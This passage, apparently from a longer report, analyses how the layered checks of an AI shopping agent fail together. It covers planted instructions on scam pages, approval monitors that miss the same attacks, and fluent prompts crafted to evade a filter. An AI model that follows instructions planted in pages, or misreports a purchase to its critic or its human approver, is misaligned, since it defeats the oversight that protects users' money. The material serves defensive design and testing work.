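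An agent can't reliably tell copies from independent reports by comparing their wording. Bara tested a method that groups similar reports and counts each group once. Changing how the reports presented the evidence altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of independent documents behind them altered it by only 0.04. The agent therefore needs to know where each claim came from.

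Extra reviewers can also fail together if they share evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers a rule that requires three approvals from five reviewers, where three of the reviewers rely on the same outdated data. One error in that data is enough to get a bad action approved. Adding ten more reviewers wouldn't help if the rule still required only three approvals, because the original three could still approve the action. The designer has to change what the reviewers read or raise the number of required approvals. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) counts independent sources rather than agents, so five agents that share a single source count as one, and one agent that draws on three independent sources counts as three.

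### How often independent confirmation exists

These methods help only when several parties have recorded the same fact, which is less common than it may seem. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on official sanctions lists. After merging lists from the same country or body, they found that about 75% had only one issuer and about 15% had three or more. They describe the issuer counts as upper bounds on the number of independent sources, since separate issuers may have relied on the same underlying information.

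Checks on software can also share a source of evidence. Researchers looked for evidence of where 450 packages from npm, a large public collection of code, came from. The npm registry lists a source for a package, a signed build record lists one too, and the code repository may list the package. For 16% of the packages, all three seemed to confirm the origin. But the build records and the repositories both depended on GitHub, so an attacker who compromised a package's repository there could forge both. None of the packages had three independent sources of evidence, though about 90% of the better-documented ones had two.

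Organizations publish official records on sanctions and software packages. Nobody has counted the independent records that exist for online shops, but a shop that opened last week will probably have fewer than a company under sanctions.

### One model that reads every source

Even good sources can share a weakness if the same model reads them all. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that one model, with one prompt and one provider, could itself be corrupted by an attacker, and that a systematic reading error could affect every source at once.

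They tested for such errors by having models read sources separately in 150 trials. Five setups used a single model, and the sixth used a different model for each source. Each setup read 654 uncorrupted documents. No setup got the same wrong value from two uncorrupted sources, the error that could help a false value win. This suggests that the problem is rare on simple payment documents, but it can't rule out a fault that the trials never triggered.

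Reading the sources separately also limits the effect of planted instructions. A note hidden in one document can change what the model reports about that document but can't influence its reading of the next. An agent that puts the shop's page, the search results and the dealer list into one long prompt loses this protection, even though the list is independent. Where possible, a rule engine should compare the sources, for example by checking whether the shop's web address is on the dealer list.

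### Independent sources for an unknown shop

Several outside records may help a buyer judge an unknown shop. *How to spot a fake online shop*, a guide from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), includes the business register among its checks. Because scammers misuse the names of real companies, it recommends comparing the shop's details with those in the register. A shop that sells energy drinks under the name of a company registered for metalworking is probably using someone else's identity. If the contact details differ, the buyer should use the ones in the register to ask the company whether the shop is theirs.

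A scammer can copy a company's registration number but can't easily answer the phone at its registered office, so that call confirms the connection between the website and the company, which a register entry alone doesn't. KVK also points to a Dutch tool that shows whether a website is registered with the Chamber. A manufacturer's dealer list provides similar confirmation if it includes dealers' web addresses.

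The payee's bank is another source of evidence. Since October 2025, banks and other payment companies have had to offer a free name check on euro transfers (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the account belongs to the name the payer entered. The answer can be "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". These checks are already routine. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

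A match shows only that the account is held in the given name, so a scammer who registers a company and opens an account in its name will pass. The check applies to bank transfers, but a shopping agent usually pays by card. KVK advises caution about paying in advance by transfer to a foreign bank, so switching from a card to a transfer to get a name check could leave the buyer worse off.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
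|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's dealer list | The shop at this address is an authorized dealer | Whether an unlisted shop is honest |
| Business register | The company exists and has this line of business | Whether the website belongs to the company |
| Call to the registered number | The company runs the website | Whether the company delivers what it sells |
| Payee's bank | The account belongs to the named company | Whether the company is honest |
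| The user's own order history | This shop delivered before | Nearly everything about a first purchase |

Blocklists and review sites also provide evidence, with the weaknesses described earlier. None of these sources can confirm the most important fact, that the camera will arrive, because before payment only the seller knows whether it intends to send one. Independent records can show that a seller is identifiable and has something to lose, which makes fraud less likely and a refund easier to pursue.

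The agent also has to track the source of each claim. The scam detector built by Kaur and colleagues records the source of each finding, whether it is an observation or an inference, and whether it supports or contradicts the assessment. A shopping agent could keep a similar list and count the parties behind the claims. Pandey and colleagues suggest attributing all claims of unknown origin to a single unknown party. Under that rule, twenty anonymous reviews add at most one to the count.

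### When the shop is the only source

If all the evidence ultimately comes from the shop, the agent can't tell an honest shop from a fake one. Pandey and colleagues prove that in this case, a check that must never approve a wrong payment has to refuse. To approve a payment, the check needs a trusted anchor, which is a record that the designer assumes an attacker can't corrupt, such as a list of previously approved accounts. In the payment experiment, the anchors were an approved list and the bank's register of account names.

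When buying the camera, the agent can often avoid the problem by choosing another shop, since the user asked for a particular camera under $900 and never mentioned this seller. The agent could look for the best price among the dealers on the manufacturer's list, instead of finding the cheapest offer first and then trying to verify it. A scammer would then have to get onto the list, or break into a listed dealer's website, before the agent considered the offer. The user might pay $880 instead of $849. This approach favors established sellers, so honest newcomers would lose some sales.

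If no listed dealer has the product, or the user wants this particular shop, the agent should stop by default and ask the user. The request should state that no record outside the shop's website confirms the seller. Code should produce that statement from the list of findings so that the agent can't soften it. The user can then decide whether the saving is worth the risk. Many people would reasonably accept a risk for a $15 cable that they would refuse for an $849 camera.

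The way the agent pays can also limit the damage. KVK recommends secure methods such as a credit card, PayPal or payment on receipt. *Essential tips to stay safe when shopping online*, from the British consumer organization Which?, suggests virtual cards for unfamiliar sites because they hide the main card's details and some banks let customers set a spending limit on them. A limit of $849 would prevent the shop from charging more later, but the user could still lose that amount. Paying on receipt would protect that money too, because the user would owe nothing until the camera arrived.

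## A common-cause analysis of a shopping agent

To find out whether a shopping agent's checks could fail together, an engineer would start by listing what each check reads. The table does this for the agent that bought the fake camera, assuming the agent writes the approval request.

| Layer | Page content | Web address | Agent's account | Outside records | User's own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
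| Planning model | Yes | Yes | No | No | The request |
| Scam scanner on the device | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Critic | No | Perhaps, in the metadata | The proposed order | No | The request |
| Reputation check | No | Yes | No | A blocklist | No |
| Person | If they open the tab | If the agent mentions it | The approval request and log | No | Memory of past orders |

The last two columns contain little that could expose the shop, which is new to both the blocklist and the user.

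The page also affects more layers than its column shows, because the agent repeats the page's claims in its account to the critic and the person. One false page can therefore mislead four of the five layers. The analyst can find this only by tracing each input back to whoever wrote it.

### Finding the smallest sets of false inputs

Fault-tree analysis turns such a table into a list of the ways a whole system can fail. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to study a ballistic missile. The classic introduction is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues. NASA updated it in 2002 as the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*.

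The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as a payment to a fake shop, and works backward, asking at each step what would directly cause that step's event. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, while an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. A cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the unwanted event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would prevent the unwanted event.

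Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can keep it running, and one power supply. Ignoring its other parts, the computer fails if

(processor 1 fails OR power fails) AND (processor 2 fails OR power fails)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations. One is "power fails AND power fails," which is the same as "power fails." Two others combine a power failure with a processor failure, but the power failure is enough by itself, so the analyst drops them. That leaves two minimal cut sets: the power supply alone, and both processors together. The calculation shows that the power supply is a single point of failure, as long as the analyst gives it the same name in both places.

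For the camera shop, let P mean that the page's false claims look true. Let L mean that the blocklist has no entry for the shop's address, and let S mean that the agent misdescribes the purchase for a separate reason, such as a software fault. The planning model and the scanner let the purchase through if P occurs, and the reputation check does so if L occurs. The critic and the person rely on the agent's account, which is misleading if either P or S occurs. The payment needs all five layers to let it through:

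P AND P AND (P OR S) AND L AND (P OR S)

Whenever P occurs, both brackets are true, so the expression reduces to "P AND L." The five layers therefore have only one minimal cut set, {P, L}. S isn't in it because the scammer doesn't need the agent to make a separate mistake.

An attacker can also arrange L easily, often with just a new domain or cloaking. Safe Browsing initially missed 87.5% of the purchase scams that Kaur and colleagues found. The page is therefore nearly a single point of failure.

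Suppose the browser also refuses any shop whose address isn't on the manufacturer's list of dealers. The scammer now needs a third event, a false entry on that list, and can't produce it by changing the page.

The third event belongs in the cut set only if ordinary code checks the list. If the agent checked it instead, an instruction planted on the page might make the agent report a false match, and the cut set would shrink to two events again.

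A fault tree includes only the causes its author thought of. NASA's handbook says that a tree covers only the faults an analyst considers realistic. It recommends drawing known shared causes as separate events and using a beta factor for the rest. The camera shop's page is a known shared cause, so it gets its own event, and the beta factor covers any unknown weakness that Chrome's planner and critic may share. Testers can find missing causes by attacking the system. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* used experiments rather than a diagram to identify groups of monitors that failed together.

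### An illustrative calculation

The tree assumes that a page fools either every reader or none, but real checks succeed some of the time. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) offers a way to account for this. It applies probability models that engineers had developed for separately written programs to systems that detect computer intrusions.

The method sorts attacks into types and finds each layer's miss rate for each type. If the layers miss independently within a type, the product of their miss rates is the joint miss rate for that type. The overall joint miss rate is the average of these products, weighted by how common each type is. If the misses within a type are not independent, the calculation also needs a covariance term.

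The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 30% of scam pages are convincing and the other 70% are crude, and that three layers have these miss rates:

| Layer | Convincing pages | Crude pages | All scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 2% | 25.4% |
| Reputation check | 70% | 20% | 35.0% |
| Person | 90% | 5% | 30.5% |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two:

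- Model: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.254
- Reputation check: 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.350
- Person: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

A designer who knew only these overall rates and assumed that the layers fail independently would multiply the rates to get 0.254 × 0.350 × 0.305 = 0.027. The designer would therefore expect 2.7% of scams to get past all three layers.

Littlewood and Strigini's method multiplies within each type first:

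- Convincing pages: 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504
- Crude pages: 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0002
- All scams: 0.3 × 0.504 + 0.7 × 0.0002 = 0.151

In fact, 15.1% of scams get past every layer, more than five times what the designer expected. This figure still assumes that the layers' misses are independent within each type. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the joint miss rate for each type would equal the lowest miss rate of any single layer, and the total would be 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 22.4%.

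Replacing the person with a check that also misses 30.5% of scams, but whose errors don't depend on the page, gives a joint miss rate of 5.2%. The model and the reputation check together let through 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.171 of all scams. The new check misses 30.5% of those, which is 0.171 × 0.305 = 0.052 of all scams.

The person and the new check each miss 30.5% of scams when tested alone, but the person stops only 11% of the scams that the other layers miss, while the new check stops 69.5%. The person does worse because about 98% of those scams have convincing pages, and the person misses 90% of scams on such pages. The new total is still nearly twice the designer's 2.7% because the model and the reputation check still miss many of the same scams.

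A layer can help even more if it is strongest where the others are weak, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity." Suppose another check misses only 10% of convincing pages but 39.3% of crude ones, so that its overall miss rate is again 30.5%. The joint miss rate then falls to 1.8%, lower than if the layers were independent. Comparing a shop's address with the real dealer's might work this way if the most convincing fake shops are copies of real ones.

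### Which engineering lessons still apply

An example in NASA's handbook shows why engineers prefer different components to more copies of the same one. A container for bringing samples back to Earth must have at most a one in 10 million chance of leaking. Each rubber O-ring seal has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, so three identical seals would have a one in a billion chance of all failing if their failures were independent. But if 10% of failures have a shared cause, such as cold that stiffens the rubber, the chance is one in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

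Under the beta-factor model, a fourth identical O-ring would hardly help. The handbook instead adds a metal seal and a fused plug and puts the O-rings in different planes. Assuming these changes reduce beta, the shared fraction of failures, to 1%, the leak probability falls to one in 100,000. Adding a tape that protects against contamination lowers it to one in a million, which is still ten times too high. Each improvement comes from removing something the seals share.

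A shopping agent's designer can do the same by tracing which inputs the defenses share and adding evidence from other sources. Adding another model that reads the shop's page is like adding a fourth O-ring. The model may notice a problem, but whatever makes the page convincing will also affect it.

Security specialists have long disagreed about how far to take such comparisons. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) summarizes the security researcher Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults, but security failures need different protections because attackers cause them deliberately. A common form of this objection is that anyone who can defeat one defense can defeat two copies of it.

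Littlewood and Strigini answer that this depends on the attack. They use the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites, as an example. Physically damaging all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of damaging one, and guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each would also multiply the work. But if all the servers had the same software defect, attacking all 13 would take little more effort than attacking one.

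The scammer's effort follows the same pattern, since one convincing page can deceive the planning model, the scanner and the person. Getting a false entry onto a manufacturer's dealer list is a separate job, and improving the page doesn't make it easier. The number and difficulty of such separate jobs may be a better guide to how well an agent is protected than a failure probability, which nobody can yet estimate well.

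Littlewood and Strigini also argue that probability applies to security even when attacks are deliberate, because the defender doesn't know what is coming, though the attacker may. Even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions. In the calculation above, if the miss rates stay the same, the check that doesn't depend on the page outperforms the person whenever more than about 0.3% of scams are convincing. A designer could rely on that comparison without trusting the 15.1% figure.

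### Why a scammer has no stable beta

Past failures are a poor basis for estimating beta when scammers keep revising their pages. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A scammer who finds a page that works can likewise copy it to many new addresses, so a miss rate measured before the discovery no longer applies.

Attackers also control the mix of attacks. The next table keeps every miss rate from the example the same and changes only the share of convincing scams.

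| Convincing share | Joint miss rate with the person | Joint miss rate with the independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 30.2% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 50.4% | 17.1% |

The correlation between the layers' misses also changes. When every scam is convincing, the example has only one type of page, and the layers' misses within a type are independent. Multiplying their overall miss rates therefore gives the exact share of scams that get past every layer, 50.4%. A tester would find no correlation even though about half the scams get through, so a low correlation is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low.

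Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring detectors separately for each category of attack instead of on an average mixture. In an experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one safeguard was a filter for unlikely sequences of words. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a particular string of odd text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that a search program had written to get past it. Its average block rate over the two sets would be 50%, far from its rate on either kind of attack.

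They conclude that a safeguard's strength, and how much it differs from the others, depend on the attacker and on the model it protects. A beta for a shopping agent would have similar limits. It could describe how the checks did against a particular set of scams last month, but it would be little help in predicting how they would do against a scammer who had since tested new pages on the same agent.

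The independent check's errors don't depend on the page, but scammers could also respond to it by attacking the records it uses. If a dealer list became a common requirement, scammers would have more reason to break into listed dealers' sites. The 30.5% in the example would then rise, though each scam would also take more work.

### The case for keeping correlated layers

Layers that often fail together can still be very effective against crude scams. In the example, the model alone misses 2% of them, or 200 in 10,000, while all three layers together miss 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000. Most scams are crude, so removing the other two layers because they fail against convincing pages would be a serious mistake.

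A correlated layer also helps against harder scams if it catches anything that the others miss. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but does not eliminate it. The person in the example lowers the joint miss rate from 17.1% to 15.1%.

Yang found gains of this kind even from the crude list of 50 patterns. For each panel of three model judges, the list caught two or three bad actions that the panel had failed to stop, counting referrals to a person as failures. The cloud rules were much more accurate but had added none.

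Old layers can also keep old attacks from working again. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter cut the success rate of the string of odd text from 32% against the undefended model to zero. It was useless against fluent prompts, though, and a designer facing only those might have removed it, which could have let the older attack work again. For the same reason, a blocklist is worth keeping even if most current scammers use new domains. Without it, scammers could keep using the same address after people had reported it.

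### False rejections, delay and false confidence

The first argument against adding a layer is that it can block honest purchases. As Yang points out, a bad action gets through only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can raise a false alarm. Adding a layer with veto power can therefore reduce the rate of missed bad actions, but it can't reduce the rate of false alarms and may increase it.

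Correlation has one advantage here, because similar layers tend to reject the same honest purchases and so reject fewer in total. If the refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests had been independent, 81% of the harmless requests would have been refused by at least one safeguard, instead of 60%.

The advantage disappeared when the safeguards ran together. Some of them changed the prompt or how the model answered it, and the full stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second set, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals. Shopping checks that only approve or reject an order should interfere with one another less, but testers would still need to run the complete system on honest shops.

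Whether a layer is worth its false rejections depends on how common scams are. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 purchases, of which 100 would go to scam shops at a cost of $849 each. In the example, the model and the reputation check let about 17 of these scams through. The person approving purchases stops about two of the 17, saving about $1,650. If the person also refuses 3% of honest purchases, or nearly 300, the approval step is worthwhile only if each of those refusals costs the user less than about $5.50.

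The check that doesn't depend on the page would stop about 12 of the 17 scams and save about $10,100. With the same number of false rejections, it would be worthwhile if each one cost no more than about $34. These figures leave out the time people spend on approvals and the cost of running the check.

A system can reduce the harm from false alarms by flagging some cases without blocking them. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) found that this lowered the effective false alarm rate from 13.8% to 2.9% in a simulation of defenses for government chatbots. For a shopping agent, an occasional flag could prompt the user to look more closely.

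Several models can read a page at the same time, so adding another may increase the cost more than the delay. Searching outside records usually takes longer, which would be annoying before every small order but is less of a problem for an occasional large purchase.

False confidence is harder to measure, and it can affect designers who count their layers without testing how those layers fail together. Patil describes the chance of an attack passing through all seven layers of his design as the product of their separate failure probabilities. He estimates that layering can make successful attacks 10 to 100 times less likely than a single layer would, even allowing for correlated failures.

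In the simulation, however, the four layers Patil tested missed 27% of the attacks when combined. If the layers were independent and equally good, each would have missed about 72% on its own. The combined figure can't show whether they were that weak or missed many of the same attacks. The layers also caught only 47% of harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, compared with 70% for scenarios Patil generated.

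Users may become overconfident too. Suppose the browser in the example adds another scanner, which catches 3% of the convincing scams that would otherwise get through, and tells the user when a shop has passed. If this message makes the user less careful, so that they miss 95% of convincing pages instead of 90%, the joint miss rate rises from 15.1% with three layers to 15.5% with four.

Nobody has measured how a message reporting a clean scan affects people who supervise shopping agents. A browser can avoid most of the risk by showing a warning when the scanner finds a problem and nothing when it doesn't. The scanner would still stop some crude scams, and the user wouldn't mistake a clean result for evidence that the shop is honest.
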